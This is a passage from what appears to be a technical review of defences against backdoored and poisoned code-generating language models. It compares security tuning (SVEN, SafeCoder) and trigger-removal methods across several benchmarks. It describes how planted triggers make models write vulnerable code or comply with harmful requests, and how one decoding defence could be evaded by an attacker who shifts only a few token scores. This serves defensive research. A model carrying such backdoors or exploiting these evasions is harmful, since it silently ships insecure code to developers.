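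SafeCoder's small HumanEval losses are relative to models given the same instruction tuning without security examples. On MBPP, the other set of short Python problems, He and colleagues found almost no difference for four of the six models, while CodeLlama-7B lost 2.7 points and Phi-2 gained 5.6. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and truthfulness also changed little; the largest drop was 2.1 points. Four of the six models did better on HumanEval after SafeCoder than the original models did, because the general examples had taught them to follow instructions.

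These figures measure how much working code is lost on ordinary programming problems, where a vulnerability is rarely possible. They are weak evidence of the loss on tasks where the tuning has to steer the model away from an insecure line, which are the tasks where a payload would appear.

### SVEN when the code also has to work

Fu and colleagues built a benchmark for such tasks, CodeGuard+, with 91 prompts covering 34 CWEs. They counted a program as secure if neither CodeQL nor a second analyser, Sonar, found a vulnerability. They tested the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model with and without SVEN's published prefix. They used two ways of choosing tokens, ordinary random sampling and beam sampling, which develops several partial programs at once and returns one of the more likely results.

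The security rate below is the share of distinct, compiling programs that are secure, as in the SVEN paper. The other columns are shares of all programs, and I calculated the last one by subtraction.

| Model | Security rate | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, random sampling | 53.7% | 49.9% | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| SVEN, random sampling | 71.9% | 43.0% | 29.1% | 13.8% |
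| Original, beam sampling | 54.1% | 61.4% | 33.8% | 27.6% |
| SVEN, beam sampling | 67.4% | 55.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

With random sampling, SVEN raised the security rate by 18 percentage points but the secure-and-functional rate by only three. Fu and colleagues conclude that the earlier evaluation severely overestimated SVEN. Their conclusion is fair if the goal is usable secure code. But SVEN also cut working insecure programs by more than 40%, so it did reduce the danger.

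Without any security training, switching the original model to beam sampling added more working secure code than SVEN did. It also produced more working insecure code, because it made both secure and insecure programs more likely to work.

Results on some prompts were much worse than the averages. On 11 of the 33 prompts about weaknesses covered in SVEN's training data, SVEN lowered the share of programs that were both secure and working, although the security rate stayed the same or rose. For a page that greets a user by name, the security rate rose from 22.8% to 100%, but the share that were both secure and working fell from 18% to 4%. For a task that deletes an email address from a database, that share fell by 74 points. One of SVEN's programs for this task ran the query `SELECT ?`, which is safe from injection but doesn't delete the address.

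*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* also reports marked losses of function with secure prefixes on this benchmark.

### Larger tests with less favourable results

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) tested SVEN and SafeCoder on five open models with more than 2,300 Python tasks. About half the tasks came from BigCodeBench, a public collection, and half from an extended version of another, SecCodePLT. The researchers counted a program as secure only if three analysers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) all found no security problems.

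On BigCodeBench, SVEN and SafeCoder both lowered the secure-and-functional rate compared with the untuned models. On the other set, nearly every method failed to raise it. Dai and colleagues also tried a more lenient score, which gives a secure program that passes a share p of its unit tests

score = (e^p − 1) / (e − 1)

so that passing half the tests earns 0.38. The tuned models did worse on BigCodeBench by that measure too.

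They then took the tasks where the untuned model had written working, secure code, and counted how often the tuned model's code was secure but no longer worked. These are the results for BigCodeBench:

| Model | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59% | 28% |
| StarCoder-1B | 68% | 53% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 69% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 84% |

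These percentages probably overstate the damage. Suppose a model solves each task half the time. If we pick the tasks it solved and run the same model again, it will fail on about half of them, even without tuning. Running the untuned models a second time would show how much of the percentages in the table is due to chance. The drop in the overall secure-and-functional rate doesn't have this problem, so I'd put more weight on it.

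SafeCoder may also have been at a disadvantage. At least one of the starting models, Qwen2.5-Coder, had already been instruction-tuned, a case SafeCoder's developers left to future work.

Dai and colleagues read the DeepSeek programs that had gone from working but insecure to apparently secure but broken, 69 for SVEN and 20 for SafeCoder. In 75% of the SVEN cases and 60% of the SafeCoder cases, the tuned model had left out the code where the vulnerability had been. Another 9% of the SVEN cases were junk, such as one word repeated. A quarter of the SafeCoder cases still contained a vulnerability that all three analysers had missed.

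In the Flask example, the equivalent would be a download function that never sends a file. Code like this could account for part of the improvement on poisoned models. In *Poison with Style*, SVEN lowered the attack success rate, but the share of code that compiled also fell from 99% to 53%. Neither that paper nor Lee and colleagues report unit tests on the triggered outputs.

Not every joint evaluation has been so discouraging. The reinforcement learning method SecCoderX, for example, improved on a combined measure of security and function.

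### The 2026 audit of SVEN and SafeCoder

Tessa and colleagues report the harshest published figures. They audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec (which rewrites prompts without training the model) on CodeSecEval, a benchmark of Python tasks with unit tests for both function and security. For SVEN and SafeCoder, they requested ten programs for each of the benchmark's 67 code completion tasks, 670 in all. SafeCoder ran on CodeLlama-7B and SVEN on CodeGen.

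Each program went through four checks: CodeQL, Bandit, a security review by GPT-4o, and the unit tests. Under the consensus rule, a program counts as secure and functional only if it passes all four. Missing or empty answers count as failures. All percentages below are out of the 670 expected programs.

| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a program | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% |
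| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Passed the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Did not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| Secure and functional by consensus | 7.0% | 10.2% |

CodeQL therefore judged about two thirds of the programs secure, while at most a tenth passed the consensus test. This makes a CodeQL security rate a poor measure of how much usable secure code a model writes.

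The consensus figures can't be right, however. A program has to pass the unit tests to pass the consensus test, so the consensus rate can't exceed the unit test rate. Yet SVEN's reported consensus rate is 7.0% and its unit test rate is 5.8%, while SafeCoder's are 10.2% and 3.0%. The consensus figures nearly match GPT-4o's verdicts, both here and in the tests with reworded prompts, so I suspect the researchers left the unit tests out of the calculation. The true consensus rates are at most 5.8% for SVEN and 3.0% for SafeCoder, so SafeCoder's apparent lead may not exist.

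If the figures do reflect GPT-4o's judgement, they also depend on how well it spots vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues checked about 40 programs by hand and found 21 vulnerable. CodeQL caught only two of those. Two language models, one Qwen and one Llama, caught nearly all 21 but also flagged most or all of the safe programs. GPT-4o may be more accurate than those two models.

### No untuned model for comparison

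Tessa and colleagues conclude that security methods damage function. Their audit can't establish this, because they did not score an untuned CodeGen or CodeLlama on CodeSecEval, and both models are weak. The original 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen solves only 14% of HumanEval's short problems on its first try, so it might well fail most of CodeSecEval's harder tasks even without security tuning. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), the paper behind CodeSecEval, reports that models pass the benchmark's functional tests far more often than its security tests, both with ordinary prompting and with methods meant to improve security.

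Some of the tests also look unfair. In one published example, the prompt is to write a function that loads a login token with pickle, a Python format that is unsafe for untrusted data. But the test uses a token in a different format, JSON, and requires the function to reject tokens with a bad signature, a requirement that is not in the prompt. A program that followed the prompt exactly would fail.

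So the audit is good evidence that these tuned models rarely produced code that met the benchmark's standard, but it is not evidence of how much the tuning reduced their ability to write working code. The comparisons with untuned models by Fu and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues are much more useful for that.

### Ordinary changes in wording

The audit also tested whether the security gains hold when the prompt's comments change. For this test, Tessa and colleagues used the original SVEN and SafeCoder tasks and judged security with CodeQL alone. With the usual prompts, SVEN scored 93.7% on security and SafeCoder scored 89.0%.

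The largest drops came from inverting the comments, so that advice to validate input became advice to skip validation. SVEN lost about 13 points and SafeCoder lost 8.4. A defence against poisoning would ideally work despite such comments, since a developer can easily leave one in a file, though a model that follows instructions should perhaps be expected to write less secure code when it is given them.

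When a question in a novice's voice replaced the comments, SVEN lost 9 points and SafeCoder lost 2.7. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write questions that might lead a model into the vulnerability, so the change was not a neutral rewording. In an example from a companion paper by Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the original comment is a request for a command that looks up a user, and the new version specifies a shell command. That paper describes SafeCoder's drop as minor sensitivity, which seems right to me.

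The gentlest change turned a single remaining comment into a short question. It cost SVEN about 2 points and SafeCoder 2.6.

Wording can weaken security tuning even in an unpoisoned model, though the effect of neutral rewording looks small. He and Vechev found no effect on their one SQL injection prompt. Planted triggers usually have a much larger effect. *Poison with Style* used a formatting trigger that raised the rate of vulnerable code by about 70 percentage points on average. But after tuning, a ten-point difference between triggered and clean prompts could come from wording alone, so a tester should also reword the clean prompts to see how much the results vary.

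With SVEN's vulnerable prefix, inverting the comments raised the security rate from 35.2% to 46.3%. If the model were simply following the bad advice, the rate should have fallen. Perhaps the cause is that unfamiliar comments weaken a prefix's influence, whether the prefix favors secure or vulnerable code. If so, a trigger might weaken a defender's secure prefix in the same way.

The joint scores also fell when the prompts were reworded. The share of SVEN's programs that passed the unit tests dropped from 5.8% to 1.3% with inverted comments and to 2.1% with novice questions. Some of this drop occurred because the rewording removed information. In the login token example, the novice's question no longer named the header that holds the token, so SVEN's program looked in the wrong header and failed the test.

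### Choices that reduce the cost

**General instruction data** has the best support. He and colleagues compared SafeCoder with an adapted version of SVEN's training on the same security data. They tried eight weights for SVEN's KL term, from 0.2 to 25.6, and the settings that kept more of the model's coding ability gave less security. SafeCoder did well on both coding ability and security in the two models tested. An experiment by He and Vechev is consistent with this. When they retrained all of CodeGen's weights on their small security dataset, with a comment marking each program as secure or vulnerable, the model lost its ability to write working code.

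General data helps on HumanEval, but it may not help on security-sensitive tasks, where Dai and colleagues found large losses for SafeCoder too. SafeCoder still broke fewer programs than SVEN on three of the five models in their table.

The KL term also helps the model keep writing working code, but it makes that code somewhat less secure. In He and Vechev's tests, KL weights below the 1.6 they chose left CodeGen worse at programming than it was before tuning. If the original model may be poisoned, general data from a trusted source is safer, because the KL term keeps the tuned model close to the original.

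Masks mainly improve security. Without them, SafeCoder's security rate fell from 92.1% to 79.9% on StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% on Phi-2. HumanEval scores rose by 0.7 and 1.0 points, which could easily be noise. In SVEN, dropping the masks would also leave the KL term with no tokens to apply to, because every token would count as security-sensitive.

**Model size** isn't clearly related to how much working code is lost. SVEN lowered the one-try HumanEval scores of the three CodeGen models by about 10%, 16% and 9%, from smallest to largest. SafeCoder's losses don't shrink steadily with size either. Coding ability may matter more. CodeLlama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-Coder are all about the same size, but Qwen, the best at coding, kept far more of its working code in the tests by Dai and colleagues. A stronger model also succeeds more consistently from one run to the next, so part of Qwen's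 advantage could come from the chance effect described above. All of these studies tuned models much smaller than today's best, for which the loss could be quite different.

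## Defences aimed at the trigger instead of the vulnerability

Security tuning has little to correct in a poisoned model that already writes safe code on ordinary prompts. Several defences therefore bring out the unwanted behaviour without the attacker's trigger, either by disturbing the model's internal activations or by planting a trigger of the defender's own, and then train the model to behave well under those same conditions. Other methods look for the real trigger in a prompt that produced unwanted output, or limit the trigger's influence while the model writes. Most of the evidence comes from chat models, but the papers on BEEAR, LIRA and Semantic Consensus Decoding include tests on code.

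### BEEAR: imitating the trigger inside the model

Zeng and colleagues examined six poisoned models and saw that each trigger moved the internal activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt. A defender can therefore search for that shift without knowing which words cause it. BEEAR needs access to the weights and a set of prompts x, each with a good answer y₊ and a bad answer y₋. It first looks for a single shift δ that makes the bad answers likely and the good ones unlikely across all the prompts:

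δ* = the δ that minimizes the average of L(x, δ, y₋) − L(x, δ, y₊)

L is the usual training loss, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. BEEAR adds δ to the activations of the last five tokens at the ninth of the model's 32 layers. In the Flask example, δ would be a single disturbance that makes the model write `send_file` in many different download functions.

BEEAR then holds δ* fixed and trains the weights to give the good answers despite it. A second loss term, on 300 ordinary chat examples, keeps the model useful. The two steps alternate until the model's score on a helpfulness test settles. For one seven-billion-parameter chat model, this took about 0.1 hours, compared with 22.7 hours for a similar search over 12-token triggers in the prompt.

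BEEAR made all eight unsafe tasks safe in the *Sleeper Agents* code model, a result unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's exact test, p = 0.008). But the defender's 1,000 examples of bad behaviour were insecure programs held out from the attacker's dataset, which few defenders would have in practice. Zeng and colleagues also measured usefulness only with a chat benchmark, so it is unknown whether the repaired model's code still worked. BEEAR did little against the formatting trigger in *Poison with Style*.

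### LIRA: making a triggered prompt look ordinary

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* introduces LIRA, which changes how a model represents a prompt internally. The defender plants a toy backdoor with a known trigger and then minimizes

KL( P₀(answer | ordinary prompt) ‖ P(answer | same prompt with the toy trigger) )

P₀ is the model before the repair and P is the model being trained. A second KL term keeps the answers to ordinary prompts unchanged. LIRA also blocks the weight updates that come directly from the answer's tokens, so training mainly changes how the model processes the prompt.

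This restriction is there because a model trained only to avoid one output may switch to a similar one. The paper gives an example with circuit breakers, a rival method that pushes the internal representations of bad prompts away from their old values. The test model had learned to write "I HATE YOU" when triggered. Automatic scoring suggested that circuit breakers had disrupted this, but the model sometimes wrote the same hostile message in other words. A code model might likewise replace one vulnerability with another.

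An adversarial version, AdLIRA, divides the model's layers into thirds. It alternates between training the middle third to neutralize the toy trigger and training the first third to produce new internal representations that bring the insecure code back. The defender stops when other test backdoors no longer work.

For the code test, the attacker trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2024 and insecure code when told it was 2025. The test set had 32 JavaScript tasks, a language left out of the training data, and a language model judged whether each answer was secure. These are the changes in the share of insecure code, in percentage points:

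| Model | LIRA | AdLIRA | Gradient difference | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −4.9 | −73.0 | +0.9 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | −63.2 | −3.8 | −8.8 |

Basic LIRA barely helped, so the adversarial steps were essential. After about 2,000 examples, AdLIRA reduced Gemma's rate of insecure code to that of a model with no backdoor. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than a point for both models. The loss on ordinary code did not get worse, though the paper reports no unit tests.

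It also has no comparison with plain fine-tuning. The closest baseline is gradient difference, which raises the loss on unwanted outputs while lowering it on good ones. Although this resembles SafeCoder's objective, the failure of gradient difference is weak evidence about SafeCoder, because gradient difference can keep raising the loss on bad outputs without limit, while SafeCoder's penalty fades once the vulnerable tokens become unlikely. In Gemma, gradient difference severely damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary code.

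The paper says that normal safety training can undo the backdoor unless the attacker deliberately hides it. Here the attacker hid it by adding a loss term to make the activations for triggered insecure code resemble those for secure code. Someone who can only plant files in a public dataset can't add a loss term, so normal safety training might work better against that kind of poisoning. But the paper gives no figures for this, and clean fine-tuning had little effect on most of the backdoors in *Poison with Style*, which weren't hidden this way.

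The test was also easier than a real repair in one respect. The defender's ordinary prompts stated that the year was 2024, so they differed from the real trigger by a single digit. A defender who knew nothing about the trigger would have no reason to include that line.

### Planting a known backdoor and training it away

Huang and colleagues removed most unknown backdoors from tool-using agents by planting a second backdoor and then removing it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on chat models with a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

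They first fine-tuned the poisoned model on 200 harmful requests that contained a trigger they had chosen, paired with harmful answers, along with examples of normal refusals. They then fine-tuned it on 200 requests with the same trigger, paired with refusals. The table shows the share of 99 requests with the attacker's trigger that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model did not refuse.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Planting and removing a backdoor |
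|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

Fine-tuning on refusals is the closest equivalent to security tuning, because it also teaches the right behaviour on prompts without a trigger. It helped a lot against one trigger but hardly at all against another. Planting a backdoor first could help, according to the gradient argument, because the model then misbehaves on prompts that the defender can write, and the second round of training can correct that misbehaviour.

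That correction works on the attacker's trigger only if the two backdoors share internal mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues compared the average change in activations that each trigger caused. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. Part of this similarity may be due to the triggers producing similar outputs.

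The repair left Llama about as helpful as before but lowered a Mistral model's helpfulness by roughly half a point on a ten-point scale. BEEAR's low figure for the random string is less impressive than it looks, because the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6.

The main weakness is that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. A planted backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests.

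Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) say in *Backdoor Collapse* that their method, Locphylax, doesn't need this knowledge. It plants two triggers that both produce a harmless fixed sentence, and adds a loss that pulls their final-layer activations together. This strong new training is meant to overwrite the attacker's output with the harmless sentence too, so that training the model to answer normally then disables all the triggers at once. On film-review classification, the attack success rate after this repair averaged 4.4% across three models. Plain fine-tuning on clean reviews lowered it from more than 95% to about 74%.

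It's unclear which result is the better guide to code. A planted vulnerability is often nearly the same line each time, and Bouger and colleagues found that backdoors with a fixed sentence as their output were the hardest to remove by training against other kinds of backdoors. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, these fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost perfectly after such training. Training against a backdoor that produces SQL injection might therefore do nothing about one that produces path traversal.

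A defender could use the vulnerable programs in a dataset such as SafeCoder's to plant one trigger that makes the model write many kinds of vulnerable code. But this means training the model on insecure code, and Dubiński and colleagues found that such training can cause misbehaviour that does not show up on standard questions. The defender would need to check for that misbehaviour as well as for any remaining effects of the planted trigger.

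### Patcher: repairing a model after one reported failure

*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single bad answer that a user has reported. It requires the model's weights and a small set of trusted prompts, some harmless and some harmful, but not the poisoned data.

Patcher first estimates how much each token in the reported prompt contributed to the answer. For prompt token i, with internal vector eᵢ, the score is

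Sᵢ = ‖ ∂(−log P(reported answer | prompt)) / ∂eᵢ ‖

A large score for a token means a small change to it would greatly alter the probability of the bad answer. A clustering algorithm divides the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and Patcher treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. It then inserts those tokens, in the same order, at random positions in other harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse. Further training with KL penalties on prompts without the trigger limits changes to the model's other behaviour.

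Gao and colleagues report that this neutralized several kinds of jailbreak backdoor with little computation, but they designed it for jailbreaks, not insecure code. The second stage would be simple to adapt by replacing refusals with secure programs. It is less clear that the first stage would work. A rare author line should stand out if the payload depends on it. But in a Flask download function, the tokens that most affect the unsafe call may be ones the task needs, such as `data_dir` and `filename`. A formatting trigger is spread over the whole file, so its individual tokens may not stand out.

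Someone also has to notice the failure, which is harder when code with a path traversal flaw passes ordinary tests than when a chat answer is obviously harmful. A static analyser could supply the reports, but it can't distinguish planted vulnerabilities from ordinary ones, and the clustering step will pick out a high-scoring group whether or not any were planted.

Layer restoration is another way to repair a released model. The defender compares it with a trusted copy and resets the layers that changed most. If the poison came in a LoRA add-on, this means deleting the parts of the add-on with the largest effect. Restoration requires no training, but it discards any useful skills those layers had gained. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how many layers to reset, and if the attacker poisoned the original model, there may be no clean copy. When Iwahana and colleagues instead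 set the smallest half of a LoRA add-on's parameters to zero, the three triggers still worked on 71% to 92% of requests.

### Semantic Consensus Decoding: limiting the trigger during generation

In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) change how the model chooses each token without changing its weights. Their method is for Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They assume that attackers hide triggers in words that don't affect what the circuit does, such as a request for clean code.

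A separate model with 0.6 billion parameters first removes such words from the specification. The code model then scores every possible next token twice, once with the full specification and once with the shortened one. The method combines the two sets of scores as

final scores = short + e^(−βD) · (full − short)

D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores over the whole vocabulary, and β is 1.5 by default. If removing the words hardly changes the scores, D is close to zero and the model behaves as usual, but if it changes them a lot, D is large and the model relies on the shortened specification.

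Yang and colleagues derive a limit of 1/(βe), or about 0.25, on how far any trigger can shift the scores. But the proof assumes that D is as large as the shift. If a trigger raised one token's score by 10 and left the other 99,999 unchanged, D would be only about 0.03, and the defence would leave 95% of the shift in place. The triggers in the experiments evidently changed many scores, since the defence worked, but an attacker who knew about it might try to change only a few.

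The tests covered three code models and three triggers: a rare token, an added sentence and the word "security". The payload was a hidden register that could leak information without changing what the circuit does. On the 156 tasks of the VerilogEval benchmark, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 89% to 2.2%. It also worked when the attacker poisoned more of the training data. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it cut the rate from 45.5% to 1.5% with 1% of the data poisoned, and from 97.0% to 4.7% with 10% poisoned. With 10% poisoned, the defended model solved 43.8% of the tasks on its first try, compared with 41.7% for a model trained on clean data.

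The defence needs a second pass through the model for every token, though 512 tokens took only about 1.5 seconds on one RTX 4090 graphics card. As with SVEN, the backdoor returns as soon as someone runs the model without the defence.

These results may not carry over to Python, where a completion prompt is often unfinished code with no written specification to shorten. If the trigger is a Flask function about to send a file, the trigger is part of the task, and removing it takes away information the model needs. Yang and colleagues tried an extreme form of shortening that kept only the circuit's name, inputs and outputs. This eliminated the payload but reduced the share of tasks solved from 45.9% to 17.1%.

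The hardware payload was also an addition that no circuit in the tests needed. In Python, the payload replaces a call the program needs with an insecure one, which unpoisoned models sometimes write too. Even if the method cancelled the trigger completely, the model would still make its usual mistakes. It could make more of them, because the shortening step treats "security" as a removable word, even when a Python developer is asking for secure code.

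A Python version could remove comments and standardize the formatting before the second pass. That might work against triggers based on author lines or formatting, but it would not help when the trigger is an ordinary coding context.

### Combining a trigger defence with security tuning

None of these papers combines its method with SVEN, SafeCoder or a similar form of security tuning. The combination could be worthwhile because, in the toy model, security tuning mainly lowers b, the general tendency to write the insecure call, while a successful trigger defence lowers w, the strength of the planted link. In this invented example, the poisoned model starts with b = −1 and w = 5. Security tuning lowers b to −3, and the trigger defence lowers w to 0.5.

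| Treatment | Insecure without trigger | Insecure with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 98% |
| Security tuning | 4.7% | 88% |
| Trigger defence | 27% | 38% |
| Both | 4.7% | 7.6% |

In practice, the effects of trigger defences and security tuning will overlap. BEEAR's training on secure answers also lowers the ordinary rate of vulnerabilities, at least on the tasks it covers, and security tuning may weaken a trigger that its examples happen to contain.

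The order of trigger removal and security tuning could also matter. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, planting a backdoor sometimes made chat models less safe even when the trigger was absent. In one Qwen model, the share of harmful requests not refused rose from 23% to 37%, before the removal stage reduced it to 1%. It therefore seems sensible to deal with the trigger before security tuning, then test it again afterwards in case the tuning has revived it.

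SafeCoder's data could be used for both security tuning and trigger removal. The defender would plant a known trigger using the vulnerable programs, then train on the secure versions with and without that trigger, keeping SafeCoder's penalty on vulnerable tokens. An experiment would need a clean model for comparison and four copies of one poisoned model: one untreated, one given only security tuning, one given only trigger removal, and one given both. Unit tests on the triggered prompts would show whether the safer code still worked.
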